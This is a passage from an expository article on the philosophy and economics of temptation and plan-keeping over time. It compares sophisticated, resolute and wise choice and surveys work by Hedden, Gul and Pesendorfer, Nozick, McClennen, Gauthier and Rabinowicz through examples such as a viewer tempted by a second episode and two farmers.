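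The argument gives less support to sophisticated choice in the coffee break case, because the viewer's tastes change. If she could choose once and for all among the three outcomes at *t1*, she would take O1. If she must instead make two choices to reach the same outcomes, sophisticated choice gives her O0, so the layout affects the result. If she carried out her original plan, she would get O1 under either layout, but she would violate separability, since she would choose O2 if the tree began at *t2*. An agent with stable preferences of the right kind can satisfy all of Hammond's conditions. Any other agent has to give one up, and Edward McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, gives up separability.

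### Rationality at a single time

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends separability by arguing, more broadly, that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times. A time-slice is the person as she is at one time. Her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about anyone else's. The past can still matter indirectly, by leaving traces in her present mind. On this view, the viewer may learn something from remembering that she resolved to stop, but the resolution itself binds her no more than a friend's would.

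One of Hedden's arguments is that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective on the world, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state. If so, what the viewer resolved half an hour ago can affect what is rational for her now only through its effect on her present mental state.

His other argument concerns personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can work out what each copy ought to believe from her evidence, without resolving that dispute. He concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention being the same person over time.

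That paper deals only with belief, and the argument from copies is weaker when applied to action. Hedden considers replacing identity with psychological continuity, and objects that being continuous with some earlier thinker is not evidence for anything. This is a good objection for beliefs, which should be based on evidence, but plans are not beliefs, and one could hold that a copy who remembers starting a project has some reason to finish it. The argument from perspective applies to action more easily. Even so, *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm that spans different times, namely that people should fill in the details of their partial plans.

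### Why changing course still looks foolish

Some changes of course seem plainly irrational, which is puzzling if there are no diachronic norms of rationality. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) tries to explain why they seem irrational with two game shows, the first adapted from Hedden's holiday case.

In the first show, one box contains a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. The contestant puts a $50 voucher in one box and then chooses which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there. A moment later she comes to prefer skiing, and leaves with the skiing holiday and no voucher. The two choices look foolish together, even though each was reasonable when she made it, provided she thought she was at least as likely as not to keep preferring the beach.

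In the second show, the host has rolled a die to decide which of two prizes goes in which box. The contestant puts her voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of holding the prize she wants. That prize turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that box and loses the voucher, but few people would call her irrational.

Doody thinks the two contestants differ in what they could have hidden. The first could have taken the beach holiday without anyone knowing about her change of heart. The second could not hide her bad luck, because the audience knew the odds and saw where the prizes were. People need others to cooperate with them, and nobody wants a partner who is unpredictable or keeps losing bets. Doody suggests that we have therefore come to want, for its own sake, to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about our own behaviour. When the first contestant takes the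 skiing holiday, she frustrates a desire she has at that moment, so her mistake, if she makes one, is an ordinary failure to serve her present ends.

The explanation must account for people who spoil their stories without seeming irrational. Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If he joins the army, completes his training and then goes home, he has wasted months, but we tend to forgive him. Doody replies that the stakes are too high for a tidy story to matter much, that a long time has passed, and that such a decision may change who he is and whose opinion he cares about. An alien with no social desires is a harder case. If it threw away the voucher as the first contestant did, it would seem just as foolish, although it has no story to protect. Doody answers that we should distrust our intuitions here, because calling people irrational is a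 way of pressing them to be predictable. That may be right, but it discounts the case that would best test the theory. Doody also admits that the evolutionary part of the explanation is speculative.

The theory also does not show that the viewer makes a mistake at *t2*. Her ranking of O2 above O1 is supposed to reflect everything she wants at that moment, including any wish for a good story about her afternoon. If she still prefers a second episode, Doody can explain why other people might criticise her, but not why their criticism would be correct.

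### Paying for what persistence would give her free

The main complaint about sophisticated choice is that it is wasteful. Thoma points out that not starting the show is itself a kind of precommitment, and that it means missing the first episode. Setting a timer may be a smaller sacrifice, but either way the viewer gives up something she could keep by sticking to her plan.

The standard reply is that she could not have had it free, because an option that one will not take is not really available. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden develops a theory of options that supports this reply. He argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires. He concludes that her options at any time are just the decisions she can make at that time. A sequence of acts over an afternoon is not a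 decision she can make at *t1*, so it is neither rational nor irrational. The fact that another sequence would have turned out better is therefore no criticism of her.

She can decide at *t1* to watch one episode and then stop, but the value of this decision depends on whether she expects to keep to it. Suppose that at *t1* she values O1 at 10, O0 at 6 and O2 at 0. If she thinks she will keep to the decision with probability *p*, its expected utility is 10*p*, so she should start the show only if *p* is more than 0.6. In the original example she is certain that she will not keep to it, so *p* is 0 and she should not start the show.

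This is a good answer to anyone who accuses her of a blunder at *t1*. It works less well at *t2*, when she can decide on the spot to stop, which makes stopping an option by Hedden's own account. The forecast that she will go on rests on the assumption that she will act on her preference at the time, as rational agents do in the model. A critic who thinks it can be rational to stop will reject that assumption, so the defender cannot use the forecast to refute him. A similar dispute surrounds Professor Procrastinate, who would do best to accept a book review and write it, but who will not write it if he accepts. To answer the critic, the defender has to go back to the arguments for separability.

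The model also has strange implications for a viewer who is good at stopping. Suppose she knows from experience that she always turns the show off after one episode, even though she would rather go on. Then *p* is close to 1, and according to the model she should start watching at *t1*. When she stops at *t2*, as she was counting on doing, her act is irrational by the model's standard. A defender can accept both verdicts, since people sometimes profit from their failings. But before, during and after the temptation, this supposedly irrational viewer prefers her afternoon to the one that the model's fully rational agent has to settle for.

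## Building self-control into preferences

A defender of the model can avoid calling the successful viewer irrational by denying the second of the three claims, that she acts against her preference when she stops. On this view, the ranking of three outcomes at *t2* leaves out things that matter to her, such as the effort of turning down an episode that is one click away and what giving in today would mean for tomorrow's coffee break.

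### Paying to remove an option one will not take

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, begin with choices people make before they are tempted. A woman picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she expects to crave the hamburger by noon, so she may prefer a restaurant that serves no hamburgers. For a standard maximiser, an extra dish can never make a menu worse, because she judges the menu by its best dish.

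Gul and Pesendorfer prove that two functions can represent her preferences over menus if those preferences satisfy certain conditions. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over the items on the menu. The function *u* gives an item's considered value, which is how she ranks it when it is the only thing she can have. The function *v* measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest sum of *u* and *v*. If something else on the menu is more tempting, she pays a cost of self-control, equal to the highest *v* on the menu minus the *v* of what she eats.

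Suppose salad has a *u* of 3 and a *v* of 0, while cake has a *u* of 0 and a *v* of 2.

| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Salad and cake | 3 (the salad) | 2 | 1 |
| Cake only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When both are on offer, she eats the salad because its sum is 3 and the cake's is 2. Resisting the cake lowers her utility by 2, so the menu is worth only 1. She would give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the cake taken off the menu, even though she would not eat it. If the cake had a *v* of 4, she would eat it, and the menu would be worth 0, the same as cake alone.

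The viewer at *t2* may be in the same position. A second episode tempts her, but if stopping has the higher sum, she does what she most prefers when she stops, and the struggle she feels is the effort of resisting. A timer would spare her that struggle, so she might want one even if she never watches a second episode. Strotz's consistent planner would have no reason to bind herself against something she was not going to do.

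Her ranking doesn't have to change over time either. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) describe a consumer who puts her money in an asset that she cannot cash early, because she would spend it if she could. Her choices fit Strotz's account, on which her earlier self gains and her later self loses, but they also fit a single ranking that she may hold throughout. She most prefers to have the money locked away and spend little, then to have it within reach and spend it, and least of all to have it within reach and hold back. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (2002), also by Gul and Pesendorfer, explains in this way why people switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the early one gets close. The early reward tempts a person only when she could consume it at once, so choosing the later one a month ahead takes no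 self-control. She looks inconsistent to an observer who records what she consumed and ignores what she could have consumed.

Building self-control into preferences removes the conflict between persistence and preference, but it also makes everyone who gives in rational. If resisting would have taken more effort than it was worth, then watching the second episode was the best choice at the time. Critics who objected that a viewer who wrecks her own afternoon still counts as rational under the original model can object to this version for the same reason.

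### Deciding a whole series at once

The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead enlarges the options a person chooses between. In what he calls choice bundling, the person treats a series of separate choices as one choice over the whole series. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, say that economists had modelled the other parts of his theory extensively but left this one out.

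Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically, so a reward *A* that is *d* days away is worth *A*/(1 + *d*) to her now. She can have 55 today or 100 tomorrow. The 100 is worth 50 to her now, so she takes the 55. Now suppose the same choice will come up three times, a week apart. The possible series have these values to her today (rounded).

| Series | This week | Next week | Week after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
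| Take 55 every time | 55 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 65.5 |
| Wait for 100 every time | 50 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 67.4 |
| Take 55 now, wait afterwards | 55 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 72.4 |

If she has to make all three choices the same way, she waits, because the advantage of waiting in the two later pairs combined is larger than the advantage of taking in today's. With only one later pair, she would still take, since taking would total 61.9 and waiting 61.1. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from bundling, because to her each later pair is a scaled-down copy of today's, so she prefers the same option in each.

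The difficulty is with the bottom row, the best series, in which she makes an exception today and waits from then on. Next week she will have the same reason to make another exception. She can leave that row out only if she has grounds for thinking that today's choice will influence the later ones. Waiting today is worth 5 less to her now than taking the 55, while waiting on both later occasions is worth 6.8 more to her now than taking the 55 both times. So she should wait today if doing so raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than about 73 percentage points. Over a year of weekly choices, about 20 points would be enough.

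Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, asks whether a single lapse has that much influence. A lapse might make further lapses more likely, or it might only change the person's estimate of how likely they already were. In the second case, she learns something encouraging about herself by turning down the 55, but she doesn't make next week's 100 any more likely. Nozick thinks the answer depends on whether she has adopted a principle. If she hasn't, one snack slightly strengthens the habit of snacking, because rewarded behaviour tends to recur. If she has, eating the snack removes a barrier to more snacking, and seeing that she broke her principle may discourage her from trying again. She could tell herself that today is special, but that amounts to adopting a new principle with an exception, and she would need a reason to expect to keep the new one better than the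 old.

This is convincing for someone whose diets have always ended with the first biscuit, but less so for someone who knows that she eats cake on her birthday and goes back to her diet the next day. She can have the series in the bottom row, and if she bundles her choices anyway, she overlooks an option she prefers.

### What one act stands for

Nozick also has an explanation that does not rely on forecasts. A person who adopts the principle "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all of them. Its utility to her then includes the poor health that a lifetime of snacking would bring, so she may no longer want it. An act's symbolic utility is the utility it has because of what it stands for. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) links the idea to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay, a founding work of decision theory, in which Ramsey had to allow for propositions whose truth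 matters to people in itself.

Nozick argues that a tempted person would not adopt the opposite principle of always giving in, because temptations are spread out over time. At any moment she is close to one or two and sees the rest from a distance. She may want this snack now, but she does not want to take every small early reward she will ever meet. Breaking the principle once doesn't use up the penalty either, because the next snack stands for all of them too. She can escape the penalty only by dropping the principle, which brings back the prospect that made her adopt it.

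Money or effort already spent can add weight in a similar way. Someone who knows she will feel too lazy to go out on concert nights can buy her tickets months ahead, even though they will still be available on the night. She will then go more often because she will not want to waste the money. Economists regard this concern for sunk costs, which nobody can recover, as a mistake. Nozick answers that even if it is irrational, a person can rationally use it to check a worse irrationality. It also gives her a reason to stand by her present principle, since she could hardly expect to keep another if she abandoned this one after so much effort.

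Nozick leaves open how people manage to make one act stand for others. Adopting a principle because it is useful raises a further difficulty. The buyer of the painting might adopt the principle of always paying his debts, but the seller would like to know how firmly he holds it. Nozick observes that a person who says he holds a principle in order to reassure others is not very reassuring, and that we want him to believe the principle is correct. If the buyer believes this, he prefers to pay, and the sale can go ahead. But he can't acquire the belief just because it would get him the painting.

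### Planners, doers and teams

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compare a person to an organisation made up of a planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about the pleasure of that period. All the doers draw on the same lifetime income, so whatever one spends is lost to the others. The planner, who cares about how the whole series turns out, can manage a doer much as a firm manages an employee with different aims, by changing its incentives or limiting what it can do. Shefrin and Thaler's agent has conflicting preferences at a single moment, whereas Strotz's changes her mind over time. They describe Strotz's agent as a set of doers with no planner, although his doers have some concern for one another.

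In this model, the viewer's planner prefers to stop and her doer does not. Calling her rational when she stops therefore requires a reason to treat the planner's ranking as hers. Shefrin and Thaler complain that Strotz relied on a judgement of this kind without building it into his model. They imagine a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner but will prefer meat when dinner comes. If he shops at three, he can't decide what to buy just from the fact that his preference will change. Binding himself makes sense only if he thinks his earlier preference is the right one, as a diner might if he knows that hunger and the smells from the kitchen always make him order too much.

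Nozick suggests counting the preference that a person has most of the time, including after the event. This rule clearly favors the viewer's preference for one episode over two, which she holds except for a short period in the middle. He allows exceptions to the rule and asks what to say if the temptation lasted longer than the calm periods on either side. Under the rule, a craving that filled most of the day would count as what the person really wanted.

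In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Natalie Gold treats a person's time slices as a team. Economists developed the idea of team reasoning to explain cooperation in groups. Each member asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. A time slice who identifies with her whole life can likewise ask what she, the person over time, should do.

Gold's example is a student called Jo who has an exam on the third day and will pass only if she studies on both days before it. Each day of study costs her 3, and passing is worth 10. A time slice who cares only about her own experience will rest. Added up over the three days, studying twice is worth 4, studying once is worth −3, and resting twice is worth 0. So if Jo reasons for the team on the first day, and thinks there is a probability *p* that she will do so again on the second, she should study if

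4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* must be more than 3/7.

This fits the common thought that there is little point in starting a diet one won't continue. Gold thinks people often turn gradual benefits into thresholds of this kind, for example by aiming to fit into a particular dress.

Team reasoning may not be needed, however. Gold concedes that if each day of study helped separately, a time slice who adopted the total payoff as her goal would study without it. The same may be true in the threshold case. If Jo has studied on the first day, on the second she can give up 3 now to gain 10 tomorrow. She will study again unless she weights her present experience more than three and a third times as heavily as tomorrow's, and Gold elsewhere assumes that time slices give the present only double weight. Gold points out that shared goals may not be enough in a group, because each member may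 hold back for fear that the others will. But on the second day Jo already knows what she did on the first. So for most students, the exam seems to call for ordinary concern about the future, and identifying with the person over time may be one way of developing it.

### Whether the richer model rules anything out

All these proposals add something to the agent's preferences, and a critic can object that such additions are too easy to make. Whether the viewer stops or carries on, a theorist can explain her choice by saying that whichever won, her considered values or the temptation, was stronger. A theory that allows this would rule out neither result, so it would be no better than defining preference as whatever a person chooses.

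Gul and Pesendorfer have a good reply, because they estimate temptation from choices people make before they face it. Someone who in the morning ranks a menu with only salad above one with both salad and cake, and ranks that menu above one with only cake, reveals that she expects to resist the cake. According to their theory, she will eat the salad at lunchtime. If she eats the cake, the theory is wrong about her.

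Gul and Pesendorfer also require preferences to satisfy Set Betweenness. If a person likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, then the menu that combines them must be no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. Someone who likes a menu of salad and cake as much as a menu of salad and ice cream, but likes a menu of all three less, violates this condition, which implies that only the most tempting item matters. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that this could happen if temptations add up. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that Set Betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose weaker conditions that cover more people but rule out fewer patterns of preference.

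Other predictions distinguish costly self-control from present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, consider people who can lock some of their savings away. A present-biased person gains from this only if it stops her spending money she would otherwise have spent. While she still has spare cash, locking up a little more changes nothing, so in their example she holds only one kind of asset. A person for whom resisting temptation takes effort gains from putting any money out of reach, including money she would have managed not to spend, so she may hold both kinds. Homeowners usually have bank accounts too, which favours costly self-control, although they may also keep cash for emergencies. Gul and Pesendorfer also accept that if their theory implies that smokers should want a higher cigarette tax, and smokers vote against it, that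 is evidence against the theory.

These tests have limits. In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control in their sense. They later proved that no finite set of observations can distinguish an agent of Strotz's kind, who always gives in to temptation, from one with suitably chosen self-control preferences. Observing someone who never resists therefore cannot refute the theory. The informative cases are people who resist temptation but would still pay to remove it.

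The other proposals are less exact, but they still have testable implications. If Ainslie is right, people should choose more patiently when they decide a whole series at once, and experimenters have reported that they do. Nozick's account implies that people will favour principles with sharp boundaries and will put even a loose aim in universal terms, such as skipping dessert most evenings *every* week. Gold cites findings that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient, and that strengthening this feeling makes them more so, though ordinary concern for the future could also explain this. Shefrin, discussing the planner and the doers, argues that three decades of evidence on saving and spending fit a conflict between fast and slow thinking better than a game between successive selves.

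A defender who accepts such tests has to accept that someone might fail them. For example, a viewer's earlier choices might show that she expects to give in, since she would pay nothing for the option of stopping after the first of two episodes. When the moment comes, she is as tempted as she expected to be, and she stops. The defender could say that the temptation must have been weaker than it seemed, but if he says this every time, the critic's charge is correct. Otherwise he has to admit that she acted against her preference, even on the fuller description, which leaves open whether she was rational to do so.

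## Resolute choice: acting on the plan one adopted

Suppose a viewer stops after one episode although, on the fullest description of her preferences, she would rather watch another. If a rational agent never acts against her preferences at the time, stopping is irrational. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier reject that requirement. They judge plans, or whole ways of deliberating, by how well they serve the agent's preferences, and a single act by whether the best plan or way of deliberating calls for it. Stopping can then be rational because it is part of the viewer's best plan for her break, even if she prefers to watch a second episode at *t2*.

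In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek writes that both philosophers argue that people who follow the orthodox theory do worse, judged by their own preferences, than people who follow a rival theory, and that both treat this as enough to show that the rival is correct. McClennen's rival theory is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even when the agent would act differently if choosing afresh.

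### Three conditions on a plan

McClennen formulated three conditions that one might expect a rational planner to meet: dynamic consistency, separability, and the coincidence of normal and extensive form. The third means that she aims for the same outcome whether she can reach it by a single choice or only by several. The viewer in the coffee break cannot meet all three, and each way of choosing violates a different one.

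| Way of choosing | Plan at *t1* | Result | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Watch one episode and stop | O2, two episodes and unfinished work | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Watch nothing | O0, a boring break | Coincidence |
| Resolute | Watch one episode and stop | O1, one episode and finished work | Separability |

Verbeek asks why the sophisticated chooser cannot reach the best outcome. The chooser rules out the plan to stop because she expects to treat the choice at *t2* as if she faced it for the first time. If she gives up separability, she can carry out the plan.

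McClennen argues for giving it up because the resolute viewer gets O1, which she prefers to O0 at *t1*, *t2* and *t3*. He puts great weight on her having the same preference at all three times. As Thoma explains in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, McClennen thinks resoluteness has an advantage when the agent ranks its result, at every point, at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice. He is applying to one person at different times the economist's idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

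This limits his claim. Suppose a colleague had put the show on, so that the viewer could resolve to stop but couldn't avoid the first episode. A sophisticated viewer would watch two, and at *t2* she would prefer that to stopping. Her rankings would no longer agree, so McClennen's argument would give her no reason to stop. The same is true of the woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural and asks for one during labour, at least if she couldn't rule it out beforehand. This result seems right for the woman in labour but odd for the viewer, whose reasons for finishing her work don't depend on who turned on the show.

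### Paying someone else to carry out the plan

In *Connections*, a late chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen describes his problem as that of an agent whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory. Temptation was not the book's main subject. The woman at Raiffa's urn is such an agent. If an orange ball pays nothing, she prefers option D to option C, so at 8.55 she plans to gamble if a white ball is drawn, but at 9.05 she would rather take the certain million.

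A sophisticated woman foresees this and accepts that she can get only C from the urn. A resolute woman gambles at 9.05 and so gets D. If an orange ball pays $1 million instead, she plans to take the certain million after a white ball and does so, which gives her A. She can therefore have the preferences Allais described and act on them however the decision is laid out.

A defender of separability may ask why getting D counts as doing better, since at 9.05 the woman would rather have the million. McClennen answers that the sophisticated agent faces a sure loss. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of the book, he points out that an entrepreneur could offer to act for her for a modest fee. In the urn example, a broker might offer at 8.55 to make the later choice for her, and choose the gamble, for $100. A sophisticated woman would accept, because she prefers D less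 $100 to C. A resolute woman would gamble without a broker, so she ends up $100 better off than the sophisticated one, whichever ball comes up and whether or not the gamble pays.

Without a broker, the comparison is less clear. After a white ball, the sophisticated woman takes a guaranteed million, which she then prefers to the gamble. Being resolute is better by her ranking at 8.55, but being sophisticated is better by her ranking at 9.05, so neither way of choosing is better by both rankings.

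### A money pump that foresight does not stop

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make when it is offered, that together bring her a sure loss. It works on people with cyclical preferences, who prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Such preferences need not be mad, as an example of Schumm's shows. Rabinowicz describes it in *Money Pump with Foresight*. X, Y and Z are boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. A person finds Y's blue ball noticeably nicer than X's, Z's green ball noticeably nicer than Y's, and X's red ball noticeably nicer than Z's. If she can see no other differences when she compares two boxes, her preferences are cyclical.

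She owns X, and a trader offers her Y in exchange for X and $1. He then offers Z for Y, and X for Z, at the same price. Each swap is worth more than a dollar to her, so she makes all three and ends up with the box she started with and $3 less.

Foresight protects her if the trader leaves as soon as she refuses an offer. She can see that accepting the second swap would lead her to accept the third and end up with X less $3. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps Y. But Rabinowicz found that foresight fails against a persistent trader, who repeats any offer she refuses until he has made three offers in total.

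1. At the third offer, she has nothing further to expect, so she accepts it, whichever box she holds.
2. At the second, she knows that she will accept the third. Accepting now means making one more swap in total than refusing would, and she prefers the box that the extra swap brings, even at the extra cost.
3. At the first, accepting leads to three swaps and X less $3, while refusing leads to two swaps and Z less $2. She prefers X less $3, so she accepts.

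She pays $3 for a box she already owned, and she knew from the start that she would.

A resolute agent considers the four results she could reach: X, Y less $1, Z less $2, and X less $3. She won't aim for the last, because she can keep X for nothing. If she settles on Z less $2, she accepts the first two offers and turns down the third, even though she prefers X less $3 to Z less $2. This works only if she can settle on one of the four. If she finds each option unacceptable because she prefers another to it, she has no plan to stick to. McClennen assumes that a rational way of evaluating options always leaves something to choose.

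Philosophers usually use the money pump to show that cyclical preferences are irrational. If resoluteness blocks the pump, that conclusion doesn't follow, since the agent can keep her cyclical preferences and refuse a swap. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that giving up cyclical preferences is instrumentally required only of people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and in different situations.

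Rabinowicz doubts that the pump shows sophisticated choice to be irrational either. He imagines a couple who own everything jointly but trade separately. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, and her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can sell her Y for X, then sell him Z for Y, and then sell her X for Z. The couple lose money, though neither has cyclical preferences and each trade was rational for the person who made it. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times is much like this couple. Being able to control one's later choices is desirable, but rationality doesn't require it. The comparison will persuade people who already think, as Hedden does, that a decision's rationality depends only on the person's attitudes at the time, which McClennen denies.

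### Two farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, begins his argument with two farmers whose preferences are ordinary. In the story, which he adapts from Hume, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together than alone. For a variant of the story, Gauthier rates how well the first farmer's life goes at 5 if they harvest separately, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he accepts help and gives none back. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation or next year's harvest.

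Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour would only leave him worse off. She can work this out, so she won't help him unless he can assure her that he will return the favour. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a bad liar, so the assurance must be sincere. But he can't sincerely assure her that he will do something if he expects to have sufficient reason not to. If he always chooses what will be best from then on, he has to harvest alone and settle for 5.

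One reply is that the farmer should make himself irrational. If he could convince himself that returning help is rational, he could give the assurance and gain by it, though helping would still be a mistake. This reply treats action like belief, since a belief can benefit someone without being true or well supported. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs aim at truth, but he sees no corresponding standard for single acts that deliberation must aim to meet. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it does most to make one's life go well, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects, and that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. On his view, the farmer should help his neighbour because only someone who deliberates in a way that supports returning help could have secured hers.

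David Velleman objects that anyone who picks a theory of rational choice for its good results is already relying on one. Verbeek thinks picking a theory this way begs the question only if accepting a theory means believing it, which a pragmatist may deny. But he also thinks the comparison with belief survives Gauthier's criticism. A good method of choice can lead to failure, just as a good method of inquiry can lead to a false belief, so success alone can't show that a method is right. This doubt matters most once the farmer's crops are in. It was useful for him to think that he should help, but that doesn't show that he should.

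### Gauthier's test

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every assurance. Someone who promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, whatever happens, and then remembers that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview should break her promise. But he can't let people break every assurance they should have given differently. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If buyers thought it rational to back out of such offers, sellers wouldn't trust them, and the buyers would miss out on things worth $100 to them.

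His test compares carrying out the assurance with never having given one. If the agent expects, when the time comes, that keeping it will leave her better off than if she had given no assurance, she should keep it. Otherwise, she should do whatever is best from then on. The farmer passes, because 8 is more than 5. The buyer of the painting should pay too, since he would rather have it for $100 than not have it. (The test has more surprising results for threats that have failed, and for the toxin puzzle, in which someone gains by intending to do something unpleasant.)

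In the flood plain case, by contrast, sticking to the plan fails Gauthier's test. If people build houses despite the government's plan never to protect them, letting the houses flood makes things worse than if the government had never adopted the plan. The test therefore implies that the government should build the levees, and households who know this will build their houses.

The test also rules out some good bargains when there is risk. In Gauthier's variant of the harvest story, there is a one-in-five chance that returning the help will leave the first farmer with 0 instead of 8. Mutual help still gives him an expected 6.4, more than the 5 he would get without it. But if his luck is bad, keeping his assurance would leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he can sincerely assure his neighbour only that he will help if his luck holds. She values harvesting alone at 9, receiving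 help in return at 10, and getting nothing back at 0. The conditional assurance gives her an expected 8, so she harvests alone.

Gauthier had earlier held that people should carry out any plan they still think was reasonable to adopt, which would have saved this bargain. He gave up that view because it required people to stick to plans they could see had failed. He now allows people to take such risks under a general policy, which they should follow as long as they are better off with it than they would have been without one. He concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them makes a life go best as judged at every moment.

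### Whether a free agent can be resolute

The superiority of resolute choice would matter little if nobody could choose that way. McClennen himself describes this objection in *The feasibility of resolute choice*. According to the critic, people can make resolutions, but at each later point they will choose as if the decision were new. Someone who tries to be resolute will therefore, on this view, behave like a naive chooser and do worse than a sophisticated one.

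This claim is too strong if it is about people in general, since some people do keep their resolutions. If it is about rational people, it assumes that they obey separability, which McClennen denies. Gauthier argues that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that being weak or clumsy does. On his view, she can do whatever she would do if she had sufficient reason, so she can stop if there is sufficient reason to.

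The critic can still ask what would move the viewer to stick to her plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice brings the best result for both. But by *t2* the viewer has already seen the first episode, whether or not she then stops.

Rabinowicz reports that McClennen gave several further explanations. In the 1990 book, adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates her options, so by the third offer the owner of the ornaments would prefer keeping Z to swapping it. In later work, McClennen suggested that adopting a plan might sometimes put other courses out of reach, or that people might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. He admitted that he hadn't found a fully satisfying account. All three explanations bring him closer to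 the orthodox theory than he may have wanted. If the plan changes her preferences, the viewer does what she most prefers when she stops. If it puts the second episode out of reach, it works like a timer. A preference for steadfastness could be something her ranking at *t2* should include.

Rabinowicz first set out an intermediate policy, wise choice, in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). The agent works out which of the possible plans she would carry out if she adopted them, then picks the best of these. Like a sophisticated chooser, she predicts her own behaviour, but she allows for the effect that adopting a plan may have on her. A viewer who knows from experience that a resolution is enough to make her stop should therefore watch one episode, while a viewer who knows that her resolutions fail should leave the show alone.

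Rabinowicz (2020) explains in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* that wise choice drops separability but, unlike resolute choice, allows the layout of a decision to matter. He concludes that redescribing the decision can turn wise choice back into sophisticated choice, but that doing so has drawbacks and limits.

Wise choice is a sensible guide at *t1*, but it doesn't settle whether stopping at *t2* is rational, because a wise chooser only needs to predict correctly what she will do. Rabinowicz allows that she may expect some of her later choices to be unwise.

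### When the standard itself shifts

Gauthier's test also seems to apply to the coffee break. Without a resolution, a sophisticated viewer would have watched nothing (O0). At *t2* she still prefers O1, the outcome of keeping her resolution, to O0. Keeping it therefore leaves her better off than never having made it, so by Gauthier's test she should stop watching.

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma argues that this doesn't follow from Gauthier's own reasoning. Gauthier needs to show that the test belongs to the *best* way of deliberating, by the agent's own standards. The farmers rank the outcomes in the same order throughout, which gives them a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating. But the viewer's ranking changes at *t2*, so if success means satisfying her preferences, the standard for success changes too.

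At *t1* the best way of deliberating leads her to watch a single episode. At *t2* she would prefer a way of deliberating that let her resolve to watch two episodes and then do so. This second way fails Gauthier's test, because at *t1* she would rather make no resolution than carry out a resolution to watch two. The first way is therefore best by her ranking at *t1* but not by her ranking at *t2*, when she has to decide whether to follow it. Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating instead of acts, but her new preferences affect that assessment just as they affected the assessment of acts.

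In 1997 Gauthier tried another approach, based on what he called "vanishing point" preferences, which are preferences about similar choices at other times. For example, even while the viewer wants a second episode today, she may prefer to stop after one tomorrow. Gauthier argued that the best policy is to follow these preferences every day. Thoma agrees that the viewer does better by always resisting than by always giving in. But at *t2* she would do better still, by her own ranking, with a policy of resisting every day except today. Instrumental rationality doesn't require her to treat similar days alike. One could reply that people who refuse to make exceptions generally do better in life, but she would still most prefer to make just one exception to that rule.

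McClennen recognises that the viewer's ranking changes, and treats her selves at different times as partners who all gain by cooperating. This description is natural in Andreou's example of someone who wants a comfortable retirement, which requires her to save a little from most of her pay packets. On each payday she would rather leave the saving to her other selves, but all of them prefer everyone saving to nobody saving. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

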